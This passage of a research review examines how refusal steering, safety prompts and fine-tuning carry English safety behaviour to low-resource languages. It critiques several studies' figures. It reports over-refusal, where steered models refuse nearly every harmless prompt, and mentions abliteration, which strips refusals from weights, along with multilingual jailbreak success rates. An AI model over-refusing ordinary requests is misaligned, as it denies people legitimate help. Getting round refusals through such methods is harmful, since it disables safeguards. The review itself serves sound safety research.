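Adding the refusal direction preserves the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along that direction, but clamping erases it for prompts below the floor by raising them all to the same value. In this simplified model, a clamp at 6 causes every prompt to be refused. Real models also use other information in the activations, so a clamp can still leave many harmless prompts unaffected.

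Experiments on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusals, show the same trade-off. In *AlphaSteer* (2025), adding the refusal direction to every prompt blocked 100% of malicious prompts under most attacks. Steering methods that try to preserve the model's usefulness blocked fewer, and the paper suggests that this effort was the reason. In *FineSteer* (2026), BiPO, a method that learns one steering vector for all prompts, stopped most jailbreaks but also led models to reject ordinary questions.

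### LSR-Anchoring

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) is the most detailed test of the English direction in African languages. Its method, LSR-Anchoring, computes a direction from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts and keeps activations from falling below a minimum value along it. Faruna, an independent researcher, tested the method on four models in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo, Hausa, Swahili and Arabic, using 100 harmful prompts (90 in Igala) and 50 harmless ones per language. According to Faruna, Igala, a Nigerian language with over two million speakers, had not appeared in earlier safety research.

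The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of harmful prompts refused. The results for Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are at the best setting Faruna reports, and those for Qwen2.5-7B are at the highest floor tested. Brackets show the share of harmless prompts the steered model refused. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Language | Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
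|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | +100 (–) | +25 (8%) | +35 (24%) | +81 (100%) |
| Igala | +100 (–) | +75 (6%) | +49 (6%) | +81 (100%) |
| Igbo | +99 (–) | – | +38 (10%) | +80 (100%) |
| Hausa | +96 (–) | – | +51 (50%) | +82 (98%) |
| Swahili | – | – | +11 (12%) | +62 (100%) |
| Arabic | −20 (–) | – | −10 (0%) | +21 (96%) |

Mistral in Igala is the best documented success. With the direction added, the model refused many more harmful prompts and only 6% of harmless ones. Llama-3-8B is the clearest failure, because it refused every harmless prompt in four languages and nearly every one in the other two.

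Faruna's abstract puts the increase in harmless refusals on Mistral and Qwen below 8%, but this does not hold for Qwen. Steering Qwen with the English direction was useful in Igala and Igbo but nearly useless in Hausa and Swahili, where it barely helped the model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Steered Qwen refused 51% of harmful prompts and 6% of harmless ones in Igala, and 60% and 10% in Igbo. In Hausa it refused 55% and 50%, and in Swahili 13% and 12%. Each harmful-prompt rate is the starting rate plus the gain from steering.

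The largest gains were on Llama-3.1-70B, which was not tested on harmless prompts. Faruna infers that this model kept its abilities because steering hardly changed its output probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the steered and unsteered models assign identical probabilities. But the 70B model's values were 2.6 to 3.5, above Faruna's limit of 2.5 for acceptable steering. Llama-3-8B refused nearly every harmless prompt at values of 4.4 to 6.5, and the 70B model may have refused many too.

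#### The sparse-autoencoder variant

To avoid the over-refusal on Llama-3-8B, Faruna replaced the averaged direction with one from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature has its own vector in the residual stream. Faruna chose a feature that was strongly active on harmful English prompts and inactive on the harmless ones, and clamped activations along its vector.

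The variant raised refusals of harmful prompts by 53 points in Hausa, 62 in Igala, 70 in Igbo, 20 in Swahili and 6 in Yoruba. Faruna states that it eliminates the refusal of harmless prompts, but never measured this and again inferred it from KL divergence, taking values below 1 to rule out the problem. But the values for Igala and Igbo, which had the largest gains, were 1.35 and 2.35. Even a value below 1 doesn't rule out the problem, since Qwen refused half of the harmless Hausa prompts at a KL divergence of 0.49. The unsteered model refused 30% of harmful Igbo prompts, so a gain of 70 points means that the steered model refused all of them. Without results on harmless prompts, we can't tell whether it refuses everything in Igbo.

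#### What the refusals consist of

Many of the counted refusals were replies in which the model said it did not understand the language, not refusals of harm. Faruna read 128 answers to separate the two. At 70B, 92% of the flagged refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine. At 7B and 8B, replies about not understanding dominated, so Faruna calls the gains there upper bounds. If such replies made up more than half of Mistral's 75-point gain in Igala, the gain in genuine refusals would be under 38 points.

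When a model replies that it does not understand a harmful request, the reply is harmless. But the model has not detected the harm, so a clearer wording or a better translation might get an answer. Only one person labelled the 128 answers, and Faruna does not describe the rule that originally flagged refusals.

#### Statements that the paper's own tables contradict

Faruna claims that steering lowers scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, by less than 0.35 percentage points at every effective strength, but Mistral's score fell by 0.98 points. That is about six of 572 questions, so the drop is small and may be due to chance. The larger problem is that Faruna did not run the exam at the strengths that produced the gains. Mistral was tested with a floor of 2, but its gains in Igala and Yoruba came at 25. Qwen was tested at 20 and 40, but its gains in the table above came at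 70. The 70B model was not tested while steered.

The multiple-choice exam also doesn't measure over-refusal, because it can test whether a model still knows the answers but not whether it will still give them to users. With a floor of 2, Llama-3-8B lost only 0.28 points on the exam but refused all harmless Igala prompts.

Some of the reported gains on Llama-3-8B are impossible as defined, because they imply refusal rates above 100%. Faruna defines the gain as the steered refusal rate minus the unsteered one. Without steering, the model refused 30% of harmful Igbo prompts, and the reported gain is 80 points, which would make the steered rate 110%. The same calculation gives 104% for Hausa, 108% for Swahili and 111% for Arabic. The gains and the starting rates must therefore come from different runs or definitions, and the exact figures in the Llama-3-8B column are unreliable.

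Faruna's results contradict the paper's proposed rule for deciding where to use the method. Faruna claims that it works best in languages where the unsteered model refuses 18% to 46% of harmful prompts, and that there is little to gain below 15%. But Qwen's two largest gains were in Hausa and Igala, where it had refused 4% and 2%, and a 100-point gain on the 70B model is possible only if it had refused nothing beforehand. A low starting rate leaves the most room for improvement, so there was no reason to expect small gains there.

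In 2025, Wang and colleagues added the English direction to models answering Yoruba prompts, before Faruna, who claims to be the first to apply activation steering to any of the four Nigerian languages.

### The disagreement about Arabic

Faruna's strongest claim is that the English direction reduces refusals in Arabic on every model, and that operators should not use it for Arabic without a direction computed from Arabic. On Qwen, refusals of harmful Arabic prompts fell from 11% to 1% at the highest floor. On Llama-3-8B, the sparse-autoencoder variant cut them from 90% to 42%. Faruna attributes this to a "geometric mismatch" between Arabic and English. The paper also reported an exception to its claim, in which the averaged direction on Llama-3-8B raised refusals by 21 points, but that figure is also impossible because the starting rate was 90%.

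Wang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Arabic was one of their 14 languages, and they name only Yoruba as a language where adding the English direction did not work well. Removing the English direction also raised compliance in Arabic, which would not happen if Arabic refusals used a separate mechanism.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model cannot explain why their results for it differ. The results differ even without steering, where Aziz and colleagues' measurements agree with Wang and colleagues'. The table compares the share of harmful prompts that the unsteered model refused.

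| Language | Faruna | Aziz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 11% | 82.5% |
| Swahili | 2% | 22.9% |
| Yoruba | 1% | 43.5% |

Wang and colleagues report a compliance rate of 16.3% in Arabic, which implies that Qwen refused about 84% of prompts. The studies used different prompts, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 70 points between their refusal rates. If Faruna's rule for flagging refusals looked for particular phrases, it could have missed most Arabic refusals. The strong penalty on repeated words during text generation may also have contributed, since it can distort a model's output.

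The evidence for a geometric mismatch is also weak. Faruna measures the distance between two languages as one minus the cosine similarity between their average activations on harmful prompts. On Llama-3-8B, Arabic is closer to English (0.90) than Yoruba and Swahili are (both 0.95), where steering worked. These averages also reflect other differences between Arabic and English text, most of which cancel out in a refusal direction.

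A clamp never lowers the projection on the refusal direction, so if refusals really fell, the cause must be either how later layers responded to the change or something other than refusal that the vector contains. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Faruna did not select the direction with a removal test, so the vector may contain more that is unrelated to refusal. The choice of layer could also matter, since Ivanova found that the Bashkir signal aligned with English at a different layer from the one she steered. Running Faruna's Arabic prompts through Wang and colleagues' procedure, with a judge model reading the answers, would resolve most of this uncertainty. Until then, the Arabic result is a reason to measure refusals in each language before and after steering, but not good evidence that Arabic differs from other languages.

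### Steering only the prompts that look harmful

Conditional steering can limit over-refusal by steering a model only when its activations suggest that a prompt is harmful. Aziz and colleagues tested it in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They derived their direction from ten high-resource languages together, so the results do not show what the English direction would achieve alone.

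The method computes a harm direction in each of the ten languages and fits a simple classifier to the activations along these directions. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the method adds the pooled direction at one layer, and if it labels the prompt harmless, the method removes the direction. The researchers set the dose from the high-resource languages, as the distance between the bottom quartile of scores for harmless prompts and the top quartile for harmful ones.

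One version of the classifier was trained only on high-resource languages, and another was also trained on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. The table shows the average refusal rates over the six languages, first for harmful prompts and then for harmless ones.

| Model | No steering | High-resource examples only | With 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% / 13.5% | 55.1% / 16.4% | 62.7% / 20.2% |
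| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3% / 10.1% | 84.3% / 8.7% | 90.8% / 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% / 5.9% | 24.3% / 5.2% | 48.0% / 6.5% |

Conditional steering raised refusals of harmful prompts much more than refusals of harmless ones, except in Llama without target-language examples. There, Llama refused fewer harmful prompts than it did without steering, probably because the classifier mislabelled many of them as harmless and the method then removed the direction that might have led Llama to refuse. Mislabelling a harmful prompt therefore does more damage here than in a method that leaves prompts labelled harmless unchanged.

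In Yoruba, Qwen's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 39.8% before steering to 48.6% with the full method. In Amharic, the classifier labelled 83.6% of harmful prompts correctly, but even with steering, Qwen answered more than half of all harmful prompts. The main problem in Amharic was that the steering was too weak or the direction did not work, rather than that the classifier missed harmful prompts.

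Aziz and colleagues also adapted two existing methods to the same languages and data. CAST adds a vector when a prompt's activations resemble a stored condition, and AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength for each prompt. With the same examples, and averaged over the models, their new method made models refuse 67.2% of harmful and 12.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 51.9% and 18.3% for CAST and 59.6% and 52.8% for AdaSteer. AdaSteer made Llama refuse nearly nine in ten prompts of both kinds, much as clamping did in Faruna's experiments.

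Human annotators checked 600 answers in the six languages. The judge model had labelled 146 of these as refusals, and the annotators disagreed with 32 of those labels, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower. The researchers also report that steering did not lower scores on Global-MMLU, but most of those scores were already close to chance and could not have fallen much.

Another test used IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Conditional steering raised refusals from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. Adding the direction to every prompt raised refusals by only another 2 to 4 points. The method therefore also works on prompts that reflect local concerns. The steering test included no harmless prompts, so it does not show how much over-refusal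 the classifier prevents in these languages.

### Steering compared with prompts and fine-tuning

No published study appears to compare steering with safety prompts or safety fine-tuning on the same models, test prompts and low-resource languages. Faruna compares LSR-Anchoring only with the unsteered model and leaves comparisons with prompting and translation to future work. Aziz et al. compare their method only with other forms of steering. Wang et al. and Ivanova compare models only before and after adding a direction.

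Estimating the difference from separate studies would be unreliable, because their refusal rates for unsteered Qwen on Arabic prompts differ by 71 points, more than most of the gains reported for any method. A useful comparison would also have to include harmless prompts and count "I do not understand" replies separately, since steering can increase refusals of harmful prompts, refusals of harmless prompts and "I do not understand" replies at once.

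Comparisons should also give each method the same target-language data. Aziz and colleagues' full method needs 64 labelled prompts in each language, which a developer could also use for a small amount of fine-tuning. Faruna argues that a direct comparison with retraining is impossible without labelled data in the target languages, but steering can still be compared with an English safety prompt, which needs no such data.

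## Safety prompts in English and in translation

An English safety prompt is the easiest of the three remedies to apply, but it seems to be the least studied outside English. Lemofouet and colleagues sort the methods in their 50 studies into new training data, new training objectives and changes to a model's internals, and have no group for prompts. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) note that most papers on multilingual safety only measure the problem. They list the 2023 XSafety benchmark among the few exceptions because its creators also tried a prompt.

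In existing tests, English safety prompts sharply reduced harmful answers on some models, but on one model the reduction disappeared in Irish, the language with the least data. Nobody appears to have published a test of a translated safety prompt on harmful requests.

### What an instruction to refuse can change

In Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, more explicit system prompts made models more likely to refuse but barely changed how well they distinguished harmful from harmless requests, as measured by discriminability ($d'$). If that also holds in other languages, the value of a safety prompt depends on how well the model already distinguishes the two.

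The refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B without a safety prompt allow a rough estimate of how often the model would refuse harmless prompts with one. Suppose a safety prompt raised refusals of harmful prompts to 80% in both Swahili and Yoruba and left $d'$ unchanged. A rate of 80% corresponds to a z-score of 0.84, so the refusal rate for harmless prompts would have a z-score of $0.84 - d'$.

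| Language | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ | Harmless refused after the prompt (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 38.6% | 0.8% | 2.12 | 10% |
| Yoruba | 20.8% | 9.8% | 0.48 | 64% |

The Swahili estimate is imprecise because it starts from very few refusals of harmless prompts. Even so, the same instruction could be helpful in Swahili and make the model nearly unusable in Yoruba.

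A safety prompt that tells a model to refuse harmful requests also cannot help it understand what a user is asking. *TukaBench* (2026), a test of jailbreaks in African languages, also sent models harmless prompts in English and six African languages. Refusal rates for these prompts did not differ clearly between English and the African languages, but off-target or incoherent answers were more common in the African languages.

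### Four ways to bring English safety training to bear

Operators can try to use a model's English training in several ways, which they can also combine.

| Method | What the model receives | Intended change | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| English safety prompt | An English instruction, then the request in the user's language | The model refuses more readily | The model applies the instruction less well outside English, or misses the harm |
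| Translated safety prompt | The same instruction in the user's language | Instruction and request share a language | A poor translation weakens the instruction, and each language needs its own checked version |
| English-first reasoning | An instruction to think in English and answer in the user's language | The request reaches refusal through English | The model skips the English step, misreads the request or answers in English |
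| Translating the request | An English translation of the request | The model handles an English request | The translation loses the harm or its local meaning, and the answer needs translating back |

### The XSafety prompts

*All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, which has 2,800 test prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts cover 14 kinds of risk, from insults and crime to messages that try to make a model repeat a harmful sentence. Professional translators corrected the machine translations. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English prompts and to an average of 15.9% of the prompts in the other nine languages.

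The researchers then tested six English instructions on ChatGPT in Chinese, Russian, Japanese and Hindi. The test questions covered six of the harder kinds of risk, for a total of 4,800 answers per instruction.

| Instruction | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| None | 19.1% |
| Answer safely | 11.8% |
| Answer safely, with the kind of risk named | 9.7% |
| Answer safely whatever the language | 12.8% |
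| Think in English, answer in the user's language | 14.6% |
| Think in the user's language, answer in English | 11.7% |
| Think in English, answer in the user's language, answer safely, with the kind of risk named | 11.5% |

An operator could not easily reproduce the best result, which is the one reported in the abstract, because the instruction named the category of the coming prompt, such as crimes and illegal activities. A real service does not know what its next user will ask. The plain instruction to answer safely removed about two fifths of the unsafe answers, and that result better indicates what a deployed prompt would have done.

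Telling ChatGPT to think in English helped less than any of the instructions to answer safely. It worked well in Russian and poorly in Japanese and Hindi. On ordinary harmful prompts in Hindi, which don't try to trick the model, unsafe answers rose from 19.5% to 20.5%. The researchers attribute the variation to how hard each language is to translate into English. Another possible reason is that this version of ChatGPT had no separate reasoning stage, so nothing made it write an English version of the request before answering. The sample answer in the paper doesn't include one.

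Adding the English-thinking instruction to the best safety instruction raised the share of unsafe answers from 9.7% to 11.5%, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They suggest that the two instructions conflict, and the answers partly support this. Under the English-thinking instruction, ChatGPT tended to open with an apology, as it did in English, while under the risk-naming instruction it explained and advised at greater length. A lower share of unsafe answers in XSafety therefore does not always mean more refusals.

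Having the model think in the user's language and answer in English worked about as well as the plain safety instruction. The researchers included this only for comparison, because a person who writes in Hindi expects an answer in Hindi.

ChatGPT also judged the answers, after they were machine-translated into English. In a later check, two annotators labelled 4,000 answers from ChatGPT and LLaMA-2. For ChatGPT's answers, the annotators agreed with the automatic judge 89% of the time and rated slightly fewer answers unsafe (7.7%, against the judge's 9.3%). Errors of that size are unlikely to explain the drop from 19.1% to 11.8%.

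The researchers did not test the safety prompts in Bengali, the language in which ChatGPT had given the most unsafe answers (37.4%), and they did not measure refusals of harmless requests. The prompts only marginally improved the safety of the other three models in the study, PaLM 2, LLaMA-2-Chat and Vicuna. The researchers attribute this to those models' weaker ability to follow instructions.

### One English prompt in five languages

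In *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared an English safety prompt with no prompt on three small open models. They machine-translated 100 harmful requests from each of two public collections into Danish, Korean, Greek and Irish, and used Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers. The table gives the attack success rate without and with the safety prompt, averaged over the two collections.

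| Language | OpenChat-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.0% → 6.5% | 94.0% → 58.5% | 4.5% → 12.0% |
| Danish | 64.0% → 19.5% | 82.5% → 52.5% | 12.5% → 19.0% |
| Korean | 74.5% → 30.5% | 83.0% → 58.5% | 7.0% → 8.0% |
| Greek | 51.0% → 35.5% | 69.0% → 49.5% | 14.5% → 18.5% |
| Irish | 49.0% → 49.5% | 43.0% → 26.5% | 48.5% → 45.5% |

On OpenChat, the safety prompt worked less well in languages further from the model's training, as expected. It removed 91% of successful attacks in English, 70% in Danish, 59% in Korean, 30% in Greek and none in Irish. On Mistral, the prompt was weaker overall. But it removed 28% to 38% of successful attacks in every language and worked as well in Irish as in English, so safety prompts don't always transfer poorly to Irish.

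On Qwen, the safety prompt raised the attack success rate in every language but Irish. Most of the English increase comes from one collection, where the rate went from 8% to 22%. With 100 requests, a change of that size is probably not due to chance, though its cause is unclear. Many safety prompts also tell the model to be helpful, which could make a model that already refuses nearly everything it should refuse less often.

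Li and colleagues then replaced the English text with a learned prompt. They started from the embeddings of the English safety prompt, the vectors that stand for its words, and adjusted these while the model's weights stayed frozen. Two terms of the loss push harmful and harmless questions apart and towards the right response, following an earlier English method by Zheng and colleagues. A new term pulls together the activations for the same question in different languages:

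$$L_m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d\left(x_i,\ \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} x_j\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the final activation for the question in language $i$, $n$ is the number of languages, and $d$ is a distance. The term is zero when the question produces the same activation in every language.

The next table shows attack success rates for Irish on AdvBench, one of the two collections. The English-only column shows results for the method by Zheng and colleagues.

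| Model | No prompt | English text | Learned, English only | Learned, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 57% | 54% | 52% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 56% | 49% | 14% |

The learned prompt made each model give far fewer harmful answers in Irish without changing its weights. The models could already refuse in Irish, but the English instruction did not elicit this ability in OpenChat or Qwen. Li and colleagues also report that the learned prompt causes few false refusals and transfers to languages outside its training. But the method needs translated training questions and access to a model's embeddings, so it lacks much of the appeal of an ordinary safety prompt.

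*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) covers ten languages, including more low-resource ones, such as Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. It tests two defences. One is a prompt adapted from Self-Guard, in which a model labels its own answer as harmful or harmless and a filter blocks the harmful ones. The other is a separate classifier that reads the answer. The paper concludes that simple defences can work, but that their effectiveness depends on the language and the model.

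Without any defence, Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to between 1.5% and 6.0% of plain HarmBench requests in each of the ten languages, and no language had a higher rate than English. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 6.0% in English and 54.0% in Bengali. A safety prompt therefore has more room to reduce unsafe answers from Llama in Bengali than from Claude in any of the ten languages.

### Translating the system prompt

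The best evidence on the language of the system prompt comes from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which wanted fewer refusals. Its staff use language models to translate and summarise rulings, and the models sometimes refuse because the rulings describe violent and sexual offences. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested system prompts on Llama-3.3-70B with 500 such tasks in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*. The model had earlier refused half of the tasks or added a disclaimer, and had completed the other half without doing either.

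The researchers wrote three system prompts in German, French, Italian and English. The shortest only identified the model as an assistant at the court, the second added a description of the work, and the longest also gave explicit permission to reproduce disturbing material. The shortest prompt halved the refusal rate, while the explicit permission mainly suppressed disclaimers. Refusals fell further when the system prompt was in the same language as the request. The researchers ran each condition only once and say that a larger analysis is needed to confirm some of the effects.

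If a system prompt has more influence in the user's own language, a translated safety prompt should raise refusals more than an English one. This is a guess based on an experiment that tried to reduce refusals, covered four high-resource languages and included no harmful requests. It provides little evidence about Yoruba, where a model may follow a Yoruba instruction less well than an English one.

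Wuhrmann and colleagues found a different effect for the instruction in the user's message. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the sensitive text than when it was in the language of the requested output. The odds of refusal were about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS, which would raise a 5% refusal rate to about 8% and 12%, respectively. Llama's refusal rate in translation tasks also varied with the output language, from 13.6% for French to 1.9% for German. Telling a model to answer in English may therefore raise or lower its refusal rate, depending on the model.

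Other experiments on language choice do not show how the language of a system prompt affects refusal. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* did not measure refusal, and Zhou and colleagues varied the language of the request, not of the system prompt.

### Translating the request into English

In pivot translation, a system translates the user's request into English, the model answers in English, and the system translates the answer back. With perfect translation, the model would refuse at its English rate in every language. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, would comply with 1.9% of Wang and colleagues' prompts in Yoruba instead of 82.9%.

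No published study appears to have measured how much of that gain remains after real translation. The closest evidence concerns toxicity detection, a different task from refusal. Lemofouet and colleagues cite Bell and colleagues (2025), who found that translating a text into English and then classifying it beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages.

The same review also reports problems with translation. Shukla and colleagues (2026) found that harms that depend on a combination of elements often change meaning in translation, so safety systems miss them. Ge and colleagues (2025) built a special translation method for Singlish, the mixed English of Singapore, because ordinary translation of safety data can lose the toxic intent. For example, a local slur or a euphemism for a weapon may become a neutral English word, which leaves nothing for the English model to refuse.

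A safety-trained language model used as a translator can also refuse. Wuhrmann and colleagues report that most mainstream models declined to translate some of the court passages, so they used Grok-4.3 because its safeguards are comparatively weak. The problem is smaller with short requests. GPT-4o declined one of the 300 harmful requests that Zhou and colleagues asked it to translate into Chinese.

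Pivot translation also takes more compute. If a language model does its own translating, it must generate a 500-token answer twice, plus the translated request, and the total is higher for languages whose words split into many tokens. Answers to harmless questions are translated too, which can introduce errors. An operator could avoid much of this by using the English translation only to check the request and letting the model answer the original. The check would still miss any harm that the translation lost.

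Researchers could run a first test of pivot translation with little work. Wang and colleagues already have English back-translations of their harmful test prompts, so researchers would only need to send those to the models and count refusals. The result would probably overstate how well the method works, because text originally written in English translates back into English more accurately than a request that a Yoruba speaker wrote.

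### The missing comparison

For low-resource languages, the published results on safety prompts cover little beyond Irish, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Over-refusal results from translated system prompts exist only for German, French, Italian and English. No study seems to have tested one model on the same harmful and harmless requests with no safety prompt, with an English one and with a translated one.

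That experiment could use the matched harmful and harmless prompts in *Minionese*, whose 18 languages include Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní. Running all the plainly translated pairs under the three conditions would require about 41,000 answers per model, fewer than the benchmark's 55,440 prompts. The labels would need a category for off-target answers, and speakers of each language would have to check the translated safety prompt, since one bad sentence would affect every answer in that language.

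## Fine-tuning on English refusals and on refusals in many languages

Steering and safety prompts rely on what a model has already learned. A developer who fine-tunes the model instead must decide whether to train on refusals in English only or pay for refusal examples in every language the model supports.

Fine-tuning on English refusals alone substantially reduces harmful answers in European languages, though not always enough. In the most detailed experiment, a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way still gave harmful answers to 9% of harmful prompts in six less-resourced languages. Adding refusals in all the test languages cut this to under 1%, but the same addition made an 8-billion-parameter model slightly worse in those six languages. Older tests with African languages found little benefit from either kind of training.

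### Early attempts at multilingual safety training

In the paper that introduced MultiJail, Deng and colleagues proposed a training method called Self-Defence. They prepared 50 English pairs of requests and answers, 15 about unsafe requests and 35 about ordinary ones, and translated them into nine other languages. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT on all 500 pairs. The attack success rate in the nine languages fell from 10.19% to 3.95%, and from 80.9% to 60.0% when a published jailbreak text accompanied each prompt.

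Deng and colleagues did not train a version on the English pairs alone, so the translations may not have caused the improvement. They also tested only languages that were in the training set. When they raised the share of unsafe pairs, the model became safer but less accurate on two multilingual reasoning tests. They suspect the refusals were too brief, since most only declined and gave a short reason.

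Shen and colleagues had less success with Llama-2-7B, which Meta pretrained mostly on English. They translated an English preference dataset and trained the model on the mixture of languages. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer. The high-resource languages are English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource ones are Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu.

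| Llama-2-7B | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| The same, followed by RLHF in all ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the model was about equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages, and fine-tuning created the gap between them. Multilingual RLHF undid some of the gains from supervised training, probably because of the reward model, which scores answers. The reward model picked the better of two answers 63% of the time in high-resource languages and 49% of the time in low-resource ones, which is about chance.

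Fine-tuning on a single high-resource language improved only high-resource languages, and fine-tuning on a single low-resource language improved neither group. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of pretraining text in low-resource languages. As evidence, they cite a version of Llama-2 with extra multilingual pretraining, which gave fewer harmful answers after the same supervised fine-tuning. But its rate of harmful answers was 2.4 points lower in both groups, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points.

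### Training on English preferences

Researchers working on general answer quality found that English data can often replace data in the target language. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) trained summarisation and dialogue models in one language with a reward model trained on another. This sometimes worked better than using a reward model trained on the target language.

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), Hong, Lee and colleagues trained reward models, starting from two 3B models, on 86,000 English preference pairs and on machine translations of these into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. In the safety part of their test, the English reward model beat the one trained in the test language in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.5 percentage points. The researchers found that training in English changed the model's existing representations least. The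 English pairs were also the only ones without translation errors, which could explain part of the advantage. All four languages have plenty of data, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model would do much worse in Hausa or Igbo.

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, varied the number of training languages while keeping the amount of data fixed. They trained Aya 23 8B, a model built for 23 languages, with DPO and with RLOO. RLOO is a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained and original models' answers to ordinary questions. The table gives the trained model's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses, averaged over the 23 languages.

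| Training prompts | DPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | +2.7 | +7.5 |
| 50,000 across 5 languages | +4.7 | +18.6 |
| 50,000 across 23 languages | +9.9 | +16.0 |
| 230,000 across 23 languages | +11.2 | +16.4 |

With RLOO, spreading the same number of prompts over five languages instead of using only English more than doubled the gain. Languages outside the training set gained an average of 7.3 points after English-only training and 19.4 after training in five languages. Adding the remaining 18 languages brought no further improvement with RLOO. These results concern helpfulness, and a model could become more helpful in Turkish without refusing harmful requests in that language more often.

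*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* traces the drop in toxic text across languages to English DPO reducing the activity of neurons that respond to toxic prompts in many languages. Transfer was strongest into languages where the model represents sentences similarly to their English translations. This similarity is easy to measure, so if it also predicts the transfer of refusal, a developer could use it to decide which languages need their own training data. However, the paper notes that earlier studies had found little transfer for refusing malicious requests.

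### The RefusEU experiment

Krasnodębska and colleagues directly tested the transfer of refusal using RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages. They count English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource.

A language model wrote harmful requests in each language, covering 14 categories of harm. Llama-3.1-70B then wrote a refusal for each request, and a copy of that model with its refusals disabled wrote a compliant answer. Two safety classifiers filtered the results. Each DPO training item pairs a request with the refusal as the chosen answer and the compliant answer as the rejected one. Each language has 2,889 training items and 1,400 test requests.

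A researcher checked 100 items per language, reading them in machine translation into English. All 1,200 chosen answers were refusals. Of the 100 rejected answers in each language, 96 were dangerous in Polish, but only 63 in French and 57 in German. Training on a pair with a harmless rejected answer still teaches the model to refuse, but not to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones.

The researchers trained models of 8B and 70B parameters whose refusals somebody else had already removed. This procedure, called abliteration, makes the removal test permanent by editing the weights so that the refusal direction no longer has its effect. They compared four training mixes:

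- English only (2,889 items)
- the six high-resource languages (17,334)
- every language except English (31,779)
- all 12 languages in equal amounts, the "balanced" mix (34,668)

The table shows average attack success rates on the test set.

| Model | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with refusals | 2.02% | 18.49% | 1.61% | 4.42% |
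| Refusals removed | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| Balanced | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

Fine-tuning on English refusals restored most of the lost safety everywhere. In the 70B model, the rate of harmful answers in low-resource languages fell from 68.69% to 9.06%. The rate still varied by language, at 2.12% in Polish, 13.54% in Slovak and 19.80% in Slovenian. After balanced training on refusals in many languages, the rate was no higher than 1.5% in any low-resource language.

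Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough for safety across languages, and the 70B results support this. They also write that the balanced mix gave the lowest rates at both sizes, but their figures contradict this for the 8B model. Over all 12 languages, the balanced 8B model had the highest rate of the four (3.52%), compared with 2.52% after English-only training and 2.13% after training on everything except English. Balanced training helped the 8B model in the high-resource languages, but it did worse than English-only training in five of the six low-resource ones.

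The balanced mix did not help at 8B on two tests of toxic text either. On RTP-LX, the English-only model produced harmful output for 0.99% of prompts and the balanced model for 2.23%. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, the rates were 3.03% and 3.04%, respectively.

### More languages or more examples

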